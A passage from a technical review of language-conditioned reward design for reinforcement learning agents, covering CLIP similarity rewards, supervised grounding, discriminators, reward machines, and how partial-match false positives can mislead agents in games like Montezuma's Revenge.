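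With both changes in place, the robot learned five of eight poses. These results use the ordinary cosine, without regularization.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

A run counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of its 100 steps. For each pose, one of the authors judged 100 runs of the version of the robot that had earned the most CLIP reward across four training attempts. The success rates therefore apply only to these selected versions and don't measure how reliably training works.

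Two of the three weaker results, hands on hips and arms crossed, probably have the same cause. Both poses look much like simply standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP could not detect such small differences. The third pose, standing on one leg, may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Neither rewording the instructions nor regularization brought a major improvement to these three poses, and large values of α made performance worse.

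The size of the CLIP model made a striking difference. With each of three smaller models, the robot never succeeded at kneeling, while with the largest it always did, though the comparison used only two training attempts per model. To see whether this jump was predictable, Rocamonde and colleagues labelled images as kneeling or not kneeling and measured how well each model's rewards agreed with the labels. Their measure, the EPIC distance, is in this case

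D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between reward and label. A perfect reward has a distance of 0, and one unrelated to the labels has a distance of about 0.71. The distance fell smoothly as the models grew, but the success rate stayed at 0% and then jumped to 100%. A designer who measured only the distance could therefore see steady improvement without knowing when the reward would be good enough to train on.

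### From similarity to success

Because raw cosines differ so little, some designers convert them into a yes-or-no reward. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, did this at Google DeepMind for agents that find and lift objects in a simulated house or open apps on an Android phone. Their program compares each image with the current instruction and with other instructions from the same set of tasks. If c is the cosine for the current instruction and c′ runs over the cosines for all of them, including c, the program computes

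p = exp(c/τ) / Σ exp(c′/τ)

and pays a reward of 1 when p is above a threshold. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences count. Suppose the correct instruction has a cosine of 0.28 and three others have 0.25. With τ = 0.01, p is about 0.87, so a threshold of 0.8 would pay the reward. The cosines 0.21 and 0.18 would give the same p, because only differences count. An image that fits none of the instructions well can therefore still earn the reward if it fits one of them a little better than the others.

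When Baumli and colleagues trained agents on this reward, the agents' true success rose along with it. True success stayed below what the reward indicated, but the researchers did not see it fall while the reward kept rising. Larger image encoders, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents. This supports the trend that Rocamonde and colleagues found using different environments and versions of CLIP.

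In the Android tasks, describing the screen after success ("Screenshot of [TASK] on Android") worked better than giving a command ("Open [TASK]"). Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because captions seldom use verbs such as "open" in this way. With a CLIP reward, a description of the finished state, such as "the robot is at the foot of the ladder", is therefore likely to work better than a command such as "climb down the ladder".

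Even with a suitable sentence, similarity may not rise steadily as the agent gets closer to its goal. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores of three models over recordings of an expert controller completing robot tasks. The scores fluctuated, even though the expert was making progress throughout.

Adeniji and colleagues concluded that similarity scores were too unreliable to train a robot to completion. They used the scores only in a first stage, in which the robot practised varied instructions, and then trained it with a hand-written reward for each task. Robots prepared this way learned faster than untrained ones and did as well as or better than robots that had only explored for novelty. However, novelty had 90% of the weight in the first-stage reward, so most of that reward did not come from the instructions.

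Similarity can also be high without any progress. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares the steps of failed attempts with those of a successful one. Repeated observations and retries match the successful run well, so the method rewards a match only if its similarity is above a threshold and it lies further along the successful run than every match already rewarded. This requires a successful run, which a supervisor with a new instruction may not have.

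### Measuring progress in Reward-Zero

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, returned to CLIP with a potential that compares the current image with both the instruction and the start of the run:

Φ(s) = 0.7 cos(image, instruction) − 0.3 cos(image, first image)

The first term rises as the scene more closely matches a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". The second lowers the potential of scenes that still look like the starting scene.

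Before training any robots, they tested whether the potential rises as a task gets closer to completion. They took six recordings of successful robot runs, covering five tasks, and chose images from 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The potential rose in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive images (72%). It was higher in the last image than in the first in all six recordings, but it rose at every step in only two.

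The rise from first to last image is weaker evidence than it seems. The first image has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the second term is at its lowest at the start of every run. Any visible change raises it, even one unrelated to the instruction. A fairer test would include final images that differ from the first image but show the wrong outcome.

Large changes, such as an opening drawer, produced much clearer signals than small objects did. In a peg-insertion task, the peg is about 7 pixels long in a 224-by-224-pixel image. CLIP divides the image into 32-by-32-pixel patches, so the whole peg fits inside one. The test used a small version of CLIP, and Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues suggest that a sharper encoder might help.

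They also tried describing each image in words first, as elsciRL does with states. A vision-language model wrote a caption, and MiniLM compared it with the instruction. The best versions were right on 12 of the 18 steps and CLIP on 13, a difference too small to show which method is more accurate. Captions took about two seconds each, compared with 0.005 seconds for CLIP.

The captions revealed two sources of error. The vision-language model sometimes described progress that had not happened, such as a peg being partially inserted while it lay on the table. When the instruction was a command, the model also tended to repeat the command's words before the robot had done anything, which raised the similarity. MiniLM, the encoder, gave similar embeddings to captions that meant different things. A richer description therefore helps only if it is accurate and the encoder preserves the relevant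 differences in meaning.

During training, Reward-Zero adds the CLIP score to a hand-designed reward. The published learning curves cover one named task, in which a four-legged robot walks to a target. With the CLIP score added, the robot succeeded more often and learned more steadily over two million steps than with the hand-designed reward alone.

Although Φ is a potential, the full reward lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because it adds a bonus that grows with Φ itself. A robot can therefore keep earning extra reward by staying in a scene with a high Φ. How much this bonus contributed is also unclear. The recommended settings switch it on around Φ = 0.7, but the CLIP potential cannot reach 0.7 while the current image has any positive similarity to the first one. If the experimenters kept that setting, the bonus was almost always off and the improvement came from the other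 part of the reward.

### Similarity in a game with written observations

Text observations avoid the problem of tiny objects because the simulator can name everything relevant. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such descriptions in Craftax, a survival game about gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. At every step, the game generates a sentence listing what the player is facing, nearby objects, and the player's possessions and health.

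The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the latest step and that of an instruction such as "collect wood". When the similarity passes a threshold, the program treats the instruction as complete and ends the run. The experimenters evaluated agents trained on this reward using the game's own records of success, which the agents never received.

An agent trained on this reward completed fewer than 4 of the 22 standard instructions, where an instruction counted as completed if the agent ever succeeded at it during evaluation. An agent trained with a second method, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues call instruction relabelling, completed about 10, and its average success rate over all 22 was 33.1%. In this method, a language model names things the agent achieved in each run, so a run that failed to produce an iron sword might become a successful example of collecting wood.

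The score was low mainly because the agent rarely achieved anything worth rewarding. The relabelling agent used the same cosine reward, but relabelling gave it successes to learn from. Another agent received the game's true success signal instead of the cosine and also completed fewer than 4 instructions. This comparison does not show that the cosine is as accurate as the true signal, because a good reward and a poor one can produce similar scores when agents seldom reach a goal.

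The relabelling agent still did worse on some instructions than an agent trained on the true signal, which succeeded at "wake up" 90.5% of the time. A low threshold sped up early learning but hindered later learning because it also rewarded incomplete work.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also reworded the instructions, for example replacing "collect wood" with "pick up logs from the ground". The relabelling agent still outperformed the others. This shows that its policy, which receives the instruction's embedding as input, can work with new wording. The experiment does not test whether the cosine reward would have been accurate for the reworded instructions, because they measured success from the game's records.

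### What "unsupervised" means here

Osborne and colleagues describe their search as unsupervised, and Rocamonde and colleagues call their rewards "zero-shot". Both terms mean no one labelled examples from the task. A supervisor can use a new instruction without collecting images of kneeling robots or marking the maze squares that satisfy "reach the end of the track". Osborne and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems, in which people had to define the state that completed each instruction.

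The encoder, however, has usually learned from human labels. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, which are in effect labels. The scoring model that Adeniji and colleagues used learned from videos that people had annotated with descriptions of what was happening. Similarity matching therefore reuses old labels from other settings. This helps explain why CLIP worked better with realistic textures than with a bare simulator, and better with captions than with commands.

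People also make choices for each task. In the experiments above, they set thresholds, selected α, changed textures, moved a camera and rewrote commands as descriptions of success. These choices take less work than labelling thousands of examples, but a method that needs them still involves supervision. If an experimenter picks a threshold by checking which one leads to true success, the task's labels have influenced the reward.

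In elsciRL, the supervision can be more direct, because a user can label a square by confirming that it completes an instruction. One or two such judgments take little effort, and the user makes them before the agent has practised anything, when a mistake is easiest to correct. The image version has no equivalent check. The humanoid robot trained for 10 million steps on each pose, too many for anyone to confirm one by one, and a person judged its behaviour only afterwards. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend independent monitoring of agents trained this way, because a short sentence may leave out part of what its writer intended.

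## Learning from labelled examples when an instruction has been followed

Similarity matching depends on what an encoder has already learned from captions and other text. *Supervised grounding* adds examples from the task itself. A person or a program pairs pieces of behaviour with instructions and labels each pair 1 if the behaviour follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. A model learns to predict these labels, and its predictions become the reward.

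In the two-floor building, an image of the agent at the foot of the ladder would have the label 1 with "climb down the ladder" and 0 with "get the key". The behaviour can also be a video or a list of actions. A standard training objective is the cross-entropy loss. If the label is y and the model's predicted probability of a 1 is p, then

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when it is 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. A designer can then use p as the reward, give a fixed bonus when p passes a threshold, or build a potential from p.

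Most recordings show someone succeeding, so designers often create the 0 labels, which mark an instruction as not followed, by pairing a recording with an instruction meant for a different one. These pairs take little effort to create, but they are also easy to classify. Training a model only to distinguish ladders from keys doesn't require it to learn whether the agent stopped one rung short.

Recordings with instructions can also train a policy directly through *behaviour cloning*, in which a model learns to output the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. This requires recorded actions that the agent can also perform, and the policy may fail in situations the demonstrator never met. A supervised-grounding model only scores behaviour, so the agent still has to learn by trial and error how to get down the ladder. However, the agent may find a way that no one demonstrated.

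### Written commands in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa began with Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. They wrote code to locate the ball and paddle, then gave the agent extra reward whenever the paddle was under the ball and a penalty for losing a life. After 12,000 training iterations the agent scored more than 120 points, over three times as many as a standard agent. By 36,000 iterations the two agents performed equally well, and by 100,000 the agent with extra rewards performed worse.

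Kaplan and colleagues suggest that staying under the ball is less useful later in the game, when the ball moves faster than the paddle can. The bonus was also not potential-based, so it could have changed which policy was best. Breakout already gives a reward for every brick, so the bonus could add little.

They therefore moved to Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Their first agent, which earned the mean score of 400, still relied on code that checked whether it had reached each location. To replace this code with a model that reads the screen, they played through the game several times and saved 15,000 frames for training and 3,000 for validation. Their code labelled which of 18 commands each short series of frames satisfied. One network then turned two consecutive frames into a list of 10 numbers, and another turned a command into a list of the same length. They trained the networks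 to make the dot product of the two lists positive if the frames satisfied the command and negative otherwise.

The dot product is the cosine formula without the division by the lists' lengths. Kaplan and colleagues preferred it because one frame can satisfy several commands at once. Suppose the first number in each list stands for being on a ladder and the second for being on the right side of the room, so that "climb down the ladder" is (1, 0).

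| Frames | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a ladder | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| On a ladder, on the right side | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.71 |

Cosine similarity lowers the second score because the frames also satisfy another command. But Kaplan and colleagues count a command as complete when the dot product is above zero, and dividing by the lengths never changes a number's sign, so cosine similarity would give the same answer for the same two lists. The choice of measure can still affect what the networks learn in training, and it would matter at run time if the threshold were not zero.

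An experiment in Breakout shows that labelled examples cannot make up for a poor text encoder. The model had to judge sentences such as "The ball is to the right of the paddle" against an image. With word counts, which ignore word order, it did barely better than guessing without the image. Encoders that read the words in order were wrong about 4% of the time. Word counts did equally well once the experimenters used a different word for an object when it came at the start of a sentence.

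To test whether the Montezuma model had learned more than exact positions, the researchers removed the game's second room from the training frames but kept it in the validation set. Whether or not training included that room, 16 of the 18 commands had no validation errors. The ladders and other objects in the second room also appear elsewhere, so the test covers only new layouts of familiar objects.

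During reinforcement learning, the agent worked through a list of about 60 commands, 21 of them for the first room, and earned a small bonus for each one it completed. It scored 500 after 10 million frames and 3,500 after 60 million, compared with the standard agent's 0. The best agent on a public leaderboard had scored 2,500. An agent that received a bonus for novelty and no instructions had reached 6,600, but with 100 million frames.

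Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because the other agents had no instructions. Their list of instructions is close to a full walkthrough. The policy also received the embeddings as input, so the bonus may not account for the whole gain. They did not compare the trained model with the code that labelled its examples, which could have given the same bonuses directly.

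### A comparison with hand-written detectors

Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, made that comparison in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their agent had to produce as many marines (soldiers) as it could. It earned the task reward only when it finished a marine, which required building supply depots and barracks first. They trained a shared embedding on 150,000 pairs of game states and commands. The agent earned a bonus when the distance between the embeddings of the game state and the command fell below a threshold, and then moved on to the next command.

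A second agent earned bonuses directly from the detectors that had labelled the training pairs. Both agents built more than 30 marines per game on average, compared with about 5 for an agent with no bonuses. The agent with detectors led at first, but the agent with commands overtook it after about 70 million of the 90 million training steps. More accurate rewards are unlikely to explain this, since the model learned from the detectors' labels. The agent with commands also received the embeddings as input to its policy, which may have helped.

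Unlike the detectors, the embedding could handle reworded commands without being retrained. When Waytowich and colleagues reworded the commands, the agent still built 25 to 30 marines. Some new wordings worked less well than others. "Choose a worker unit", for example, landed in an ambiguous region between groups of game states.

### Descriptions from crowd workers

Goyal and colleagues used descriptions written by people instead of code that labels examples. They cut 20 recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge into 2,708 three-second clips and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, how they would tell a friend to play the same way. After discarding sets of descriptions that included remarks such as "Good game!", they had 6,870 descriptions. Many still had spelling mistakes or were as vague as "wait".

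Their model, called LEARN, never receives an image. It receives the share of time spent on each of the game's 18 actions. If a clip has eight steps of "down" and two of "left", the list contains 0.8, 0.2 and sixteen zeros. For positive examples, they paired these lists with the clip's own description. For negative examples, they paired a list with another clip's description, or a description with a random list. The model outputs the probability p_R that the two are related and p_U that they are unrelated, and the potential is

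φ = p_R − p_U

An agent whose actions fit the description with a probability of 0.9 therefore has a potential of 0.8.

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 routes through the game's rooms, giving agents a task reward of 1 for reaching the end. Over 500,000 training steps, agents with the language reward completed the route 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times without it. The language reward made learning significantly faster on 11 routes and slower on one. By the end of training, policies learned with it were significantly better on eight routes and did not differ significantly on the other seven.

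The results for individual descriptions help explain this pattern. With "climb down the ladder", the reward rose slightly when "down" made up a larger share of the agent's actions, and fell when any other action did. One longer route went left under some skulls and then down a ladder. Two descriptions of it mentioned the ladder, and both sped up learning. A third mentioned only going left under the skulls, and it did not significantly improve learning. With that description, the reward fell as the agent used "down" more, although the route required going down.

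LEARN slowed learning on one route, where the descriptions included the word "jump". Players usually jump while moving left or right, and people use "jump" for both of those actions as well as for jumping straight up, so the model had trouble connecting the word to any of the three.

Action counts also leave out the order of actions and the objects involved, so "go left, then down" gives the same counts as "go down, then left", and climbing down a ladder gives the same counts as climbing down a rope. Goyal and colleagues think the method works anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction.

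On one route, the researchers added random noise to the potential, and the agent still learned faster than it did without language, even with a good deal of noise. They take this as a sign that the predictions are robust, but it could also mean that part of the gain does not depend on the words. Other researchers challenged these results in 2023.

In *PixL2R* (2020), Goyal, Niekum and Mooney replaced the action counts with video from three cameras, so that the model could use information about objects and the order of events. They collected 520 descriptions of a simulated robot arm doing 13 tasks, such as turning a tap. Because an agent needs rewards before it finishes a task, they also trained the model on the opening parts of videos. A video cut off after l of its L frames had a target score of l/L with a matching description and −l/L with a wrong one. Very short openings therefore had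 targets near zero, since they didn't show what the robot was about to do.

When the model had to classify every partial video only as related or unrelated, the language reward no longer gave a significant improvement over a hand-designed reward. Ignoring the order of the frames also removed the improvement. Ignoring the order of the words made little difference, because the descriptions were simple enough that the words identified the task in any order.

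### Training a discriminator alongside the policy

Kaplan, Waytowich and Goyal and their colleagues all finished training their models before the agent began to learn. An agent practising at random can reach situations that appear in no recording, and a finished model may reward them by mistake. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues kept training their model on the agent's own behaviour in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). Their method, AGILE, uses a discriminator, a model that learns to tell two sources of examples apart.

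The agent moves coloured blocks around a grid. The positive examples are instructions paired with images of the finished arrangement, such as a red circle directly above a blue square. The negative examples are states that the agent has just reached, paired with the instruction it was following. A discriminator trained on these examples estimates D(c, s), the probability that state s completes instruction c. The reward is 1 when D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If a wrong arrangement earns the agent reward, it becomes a negative example that the discriminator can learn to reject.

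A successful agent also produces correct arrangements, and these become negative examples too, which makes the discriminator worse and then the policy. Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the agent's states by the discriminator's score and discarded the highest-scoring ones, which were most likely to be correct. They got the best results by keeping only the lowest 25%. Keeping more made learning faster at first, but performance declined after 100 to 200 million steps.

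On a task with 990 possible instructions, the agent reached a success rate of 99.5%. An agent that used the same algorithm with the true reward learned less easily, and reached 99.9% only when it was also trained to predict rewards. In the first 20 million steps, the discriminator had a false positive rate of 20–50%, and Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these errors gave the agent easier goals to start with. Further training of the discriminator later corrected the errors, which would not be possible for a model with fixed weights.

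With 8,000 examples, AGILE's agent succeeded 60% of the time, and its best results required more than 100,000. The agent did equally well on instructions held out from training, although these recombined familiar words. The instructions came from a small formal grammar, not from people.

Bahdanau and colleagues then changed the environment so that red squares could not move. Success on instructions that mentioned red squares fell from 98% to 52%. They trained the policy further with the old discriminator, keeping its weights fixed, and success rose to 69.3%. Some of the policy's old ways of making an arrangement no longer worked, and a recording of someone pushing a red square would have been useless, but the discriminator could still recognize a finished arrangement.

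In a final experiment, the agent had to learn to arrange blocks into shapes such as an L without a hand-written reward function. The 36 instructions covered 390 million correct arrangements. After training on 100,000 of these arrangements, the best of ten agents produced the right shape in 58% of 200 trials, judged by eye. It succeeded in 92% of trials with four blocks but only 24% with eight, where blocks of another colour got in the way.

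### Learning symbols and combining them

The number of possible instructions grows very quickly with their length, so a model that learns whole instructions needs examples of many of them. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead labels simple facts, called symbols, and combines them by fixed rules. In its grid world, the symbols are red, green, blue, triangle and circle, and each is true when the agent stands on an object of that kind. A classifier learns to recognize the symbols from labelled recordings.

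The supervisor then writes the task as a *reward machine*, a set of stages with a condition for leaving each one. For "climb down the ladder, then get the key", the first stage ends when the agent is at the foot of the ladder. The second ends when the agent has the key, and the agent then receives a reward of 1. The current stage is part of the agent's input.

The agent still rarely receives a reward on long tasks, so Li and colleagues add a shaping reward. A network learns from the same recordings to estimate how quickly the agent could make each symbol true or false. Five symbols need only ten estimates, two for each. The program takes the higher of the two symbols' estimates for "red or blue" and the lower for "red and triangle". If red has a value of 0.9 and triangle 0.4, "red and triangle" has a value of 0.4.

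This rule is rough, because an agent next to a red circle and a blue triangle has high values for both red and triangle, even if the only red triangle is far away. Li and colleagues use the result as a potential but leave out the discount factor. They found that this worked much better, though it loses some of the theoretical guarantees.

The data for the grid world were 5,000 recordings of random movement. For a simulated robot arm with drawers and boxes, Li and colleagues steered the robot themselves and made 350 recordings, in which it never deliberately handled more than one box. They compared their method with two that learned from the same recordings without composing symbols: a reward model trained to predict the test tasks' rewards directly, and behaviour cloning from any recording that earned a positive return. Both had the advantage of being given the test tasks in advance.

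| Task | Composed symbols | End-to-end reward model | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The same sequence, as often as possible | 5.36 | 0 | 0.04 |
| All six objects, in a fixed order of colours | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 | −0.85 |
| Lift the red box for as long as possible | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
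| Find the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are average true returns, with a maximum of 1 for tasks that end on success. With composed symbols, the robot also learned to pick up three boxes in order, which it never did in the recordings.

In the grid world, the end-to-end reward model gave almost no reward to anything, probably because so few recordings contained a success. More worryingly, with the robot arm, the agent received high rewards from the model while its true return stayed near zero.

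The comparison is strong evidence that composition helps when labels are scarce. It is weaker evidence about end-to-end learning with plenty of data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose recordings with few successes. Their method also started with the correct rules for "and", "or" and "then", which the other methods had to infer.

If a supervisor writes instructions in English, they must be translated into a reward machine. Li and colleagues had two OpenAI models translate each of the four grid-world tasks five times. o3 was correct every time. GPT-4o succeeded on three tasks but got one transition wrong in each attempt at the fourth, which needs about ten stages. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a general-purpose model writes the reward machine and also the functions that detect its symbols, so no one has to label recordings.

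### Supervised grounding compared with similarity matching

Both methods can end in almost the same calculation. Kaplan and colleagues take the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding, while Rocamonde and colleagues take their cosine similarity. But Kaplan's networks learned from game frames labelled with completed commands, whereas CLIP, which Rocamonde and colleagues use, learned from captioned pictures of many subjects.

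In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) directly test how much this matters. They took LIV, a model trained on kitchen videos that scores an image by comparing its embedding with the instruction's, and trained it further on 100 demonstrations of 20 simulated robot tasks. They then tested both versions on 17 new tasks in the same simulator, along with other reward models, including RoboCLIP, which uses a ready-made video encoder, and GVL, which uses Google's Gemini model to estimate progress. They also tested their own model, ReWiND, which learns to predict how far through a task each video frame is.

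| Reward | Trained on the 100 demonstrations | Rises with progress | Ranks failures below successes | Works with new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | No | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| LIV with further training | Yes | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| RoboCLIP | No | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GVL | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| ReWiND | Yes | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The scores are correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Both versions of LIV compare embeddings in the same way, so the improvement from useless to moderately good came from further training. But GVL used no demonstrations and did about as well as the retrained LIV, so labels may matter less when the general-purpose model is strong enough.

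The main advantage of similarity matching is that it needs no labels from the task. Supervised grounding has needed anything from 100 demonstrations to more than 100,000 examples, although one trained model can serve many instructions. ReWiND also used about 356,000 recordings from a public robot dataset. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) argues that scores from general vision-language models are too uneven from one moment to the next to guide learning well, and that large trained reward models can need hours of extra training for each task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses three to ten demonstrations to improve the instruction's wording, which aims to reduce false positive rewards without losing correct ones.

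A general text encoder has learned from far more language than any set of task labels contains, but training on a few fixed instructions can waste this advantage. The retrained LIV scored 0.55 with the original instructions but 0.27 on average when Zhang, Luo and colleagues included rewordings such as "shut the door" for "close the door". For ReWiND, they kept the text encoder fixed and had a language model write five to ten extra wordings for each training task. Without these extra wordings, ReWiND's score in the last column fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

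**New environments.** CLIP gave better rewards when a simulator looked more like a photograph. Supervised grounding can adapt to an unusual appearance, but only if the labelled examples include it. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues left out the 100 demonstrations and trained ReWiND only on the public recordings, its reward still rose with progress in successful attempts at new tasks (0.77), but its score for ranking failures below successes fell from 0.82 to 0.18. The ranking matters more because an agent spends most of its early training failing. Goyal and colleagues likewise expect PixL2R to work on new tasks only when the objects and vocabulary closely match its training data.

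CLIP could not teach a robot to cross its arms, probably because the pose looks so much like standing. Labels can help a model learn such small differences if the negative examples contain them. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models on 45,072 pairs of robot videos and instructions, each scored from 1 for no success to 5 for complete success. Most of the original videos showed successes, so they created failures by changing the instruction for a video or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial failure when the instruction was changed to putting it on a shelf.

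The smaller of their two models was wrong by 0.85 points on average with these near misses and by 1.45 without them. Real failures recorded on a single type of robot were not enough to prevent the larger error, although the model still did well on that robot.

Training lowered the larger model's error from 0.89 to 0.67. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69 without this training, and since all the general models tested date from 2025, newer ones may match the trained model. The trained model also did worse on one two-armed robot, with an error of 1.39.

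*RoboJev* (2026) presents another model trained on labelled successes and failures, but does not test whether a robot can learn from its judgments. Lee and colleagues tested this with their own larger model, using a real robot arm and two tasks that were not in the training data. The arm initially succeeded in 5% of attempts at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and 10% of attempts at opening a drawer. Practising with the model's rewards raised these rates to 50% and 80%. Rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics but not trained on these labels, raised them to 10% and 45%. Rewards from a person who watched each attempt raised them to 75% and 90%.

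## Rewards paid for partial and false matches

An agent that stands beside the ladder without climbing down has met part of the instruction "climb down the ladder". Its behaviour is a partial match, and any reward the program pays for it is a false positive reward. Some researchers argue that such rewards can keep an agent from ever learning the full instruction. Their argument has four steps:

1. An instruction combines several conditions, on actions, objects and the order of events.
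2. A score that varies smoothly gives some credit to behaviour that meets only some of the conditions.
3. The agent can collect this credit repeatedly.
4. The agent may therefore learn the easy part of the instruction and never the rest.

### Several conditions in one sentence

*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) describes an instruction by the actions the supervisor wants, the states the agent should pass through, and the order in which these occur. Behaviour matches the instruction only if it satisfies all of these conditions. Splitting an instruction into steps doesn't prevent partial matches, because even "cut down the tree" names both an action and an object, and an agent that cuts down a fence gets only the action right.

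Leaving a step out of an instruction apparently does less harm than leaving out a whole kind of condition. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn made their instructions vaguer in both ways. Omitting intermediate steps did not significantly slow learning, because the agent could fill the gaps. Learning became slower and more erratic when they removed everything about actions, so that the instruction named only places to reach.

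### Partial credit from smooth scores

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, makes many small adjustments and tends to produce networks whose outputs change gradually. A cosine similarity or predicted probability therefore drops somewhat, but seldom to zero, when behaviour meets only part of an instruction.

A threshold can turn a gradual score into an all-or-nothing reward. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn argue that no single threshold is reliable, because a low score can mean either a partial match or an uncertain model. Suppose a program scores the climbing and the ladder separately and averages the two. An agent that climbs down a rope might get 1 for the climbing and 0.2 for the ladder, while an agent that climbs down a badly lit ladder might get 0.6 for each. Both average 0.6, so no threshold can accept the second agent and reject the first.

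Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested whether trained models make such mistakes. They fine-tuned CLIP on recordings from Montezuma's Revenge, from the survival game Crafter, and from Minigrid, where an agent walks through rooms and touches objects in a given order. They then took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and made them no longer match by playing the recording backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction, or joining two pairs and then swapping the order or cutting off the end of one side. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores, even though they had trained on similar pairs as negative examples.

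Huang, Liu and colleagues divide the errors into two kinds. In *state entanglement*, instructions with similar wording describe different outcomes, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". In *composition insensitivity*, the score doesn't account for missing parts or their order. For "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", a model might reward an agent for only picking up the tool. For "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", it might reward the dangerous order as well as the safe one. These errors came from trained encoders, unlike word counts, which fail on order and negation by design.

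### Collecting the same credit again

An agent can collect partial credit repeatedly from many similarity rewards, because they are given at every step and never taken back. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting the reward when the agent leaves a promising state, and giving a bonus only once also prevents it.

The two reward programs that Huang, Liu and colleagues tested cap the reward for each instruction instead. At each step, the program gives the agent the cosine similarity as reward, and it moves on to the next instruction when the total reaches 2. An agent that scores 0.25 per step simply by standing near the ladder therefore reaches the cap after eight steps, and the program treats the ladder instruction as complete. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents also received reward for falling off cliffs.

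### Whether the agent gets stuck

Completing an instruction usually earns more reward than completing part of it, so the policy with the highest reward may still be the one that follows the full instruction. But an agent can only reinforce behaviour that it has tried. Suppose random play earns 0.5 for a partial match in one run out of 10, and 1 for a full match in one run out of 10,000. Partial matches then supply 500 times as much of the agent's reward as full ones. Early learning mostly reinforces partial matches, and an agent that keeps repeating them is less likely to discover how to complete the instruction.

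Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn tried to prove that this slows learning. Their proof concerns actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy together with an estimate of its returns. Let G_full be the average return of policies that reach the goal, G_part the average return of policies that match only partially, and P the probability that the current policy reaches the goal. They write the policy update as

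c · G_part · ∇π + (G_full − G_part) · P · ∇π

where c is treated as a constant and ∇π is the change that makes the chosen action more likely. They interpret the first term as a pull away from the goal. The second term, which they interpret as progress, shrinks as G_part grows.

The proof assumes that actions have fixed outcomes, that partially matching policies never reach the goal, and that the network can represent a good policy. Its main weakness, though, is that the formula doesn't show that learning slows down. Both terms multiply the same ∇π, so a larger G_part makes the whole update bigger without changing its direction. Huang, Liu and colleagues later marked a reworked version of the proof as deprecated after a reviewer found problems with it.

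Their replacement argument compares two kinds of error. A false positive makes a state look closer to the goal than it is, so the agent returns to it and may find more overrated states nearby. A false negative makes a state look worse than it is, so the agent has no reason to seek it out. Using earlier results on reinforcement learning with rough value estimates, they show that one limit on the resulting loss of performance still holds when values are underestimated but can fail when they are overestimated. This is a better argument, but losing a guaranteed limit does not prove that an agent will do worse, which has to be shown by experiments.

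### Three reward rules in Montezuma's Revenge

To separate partial credit from recognition errors, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn simulated a reward model that compares the agent's actual states and actions with target sequences for each instruction. They took the instructions from game forums and tried three rules:

- **Rule 1** pays 1 for a full match, and only if the agent follows the instructions in order.
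- **Rule 2** also pays 0.5 for a partial match, still in order.
- **Rule 3** pays for full and partial matches in any order.

The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm, and random network distillation (RND), which adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Each agent trained for 20 million frames, with ten runs per setting in each of three rooms. In each table cell, the first number measures how early and how often the agent won during training, and the percentage is the share of runs that ever reached the goal.

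| Reward added to the task reward | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus only | 0.20 (100%) | 0.63 (100%) | 0.82 (100%) |
| Novelty bonus and Rule 1 | 0.43 (100%) | 0.57 (100%) | 0.82 (100%) |
| Novelty bonus and Rule 2 | 0.23 (50%) | 0.17 (70%) | 0.16 (100%) |
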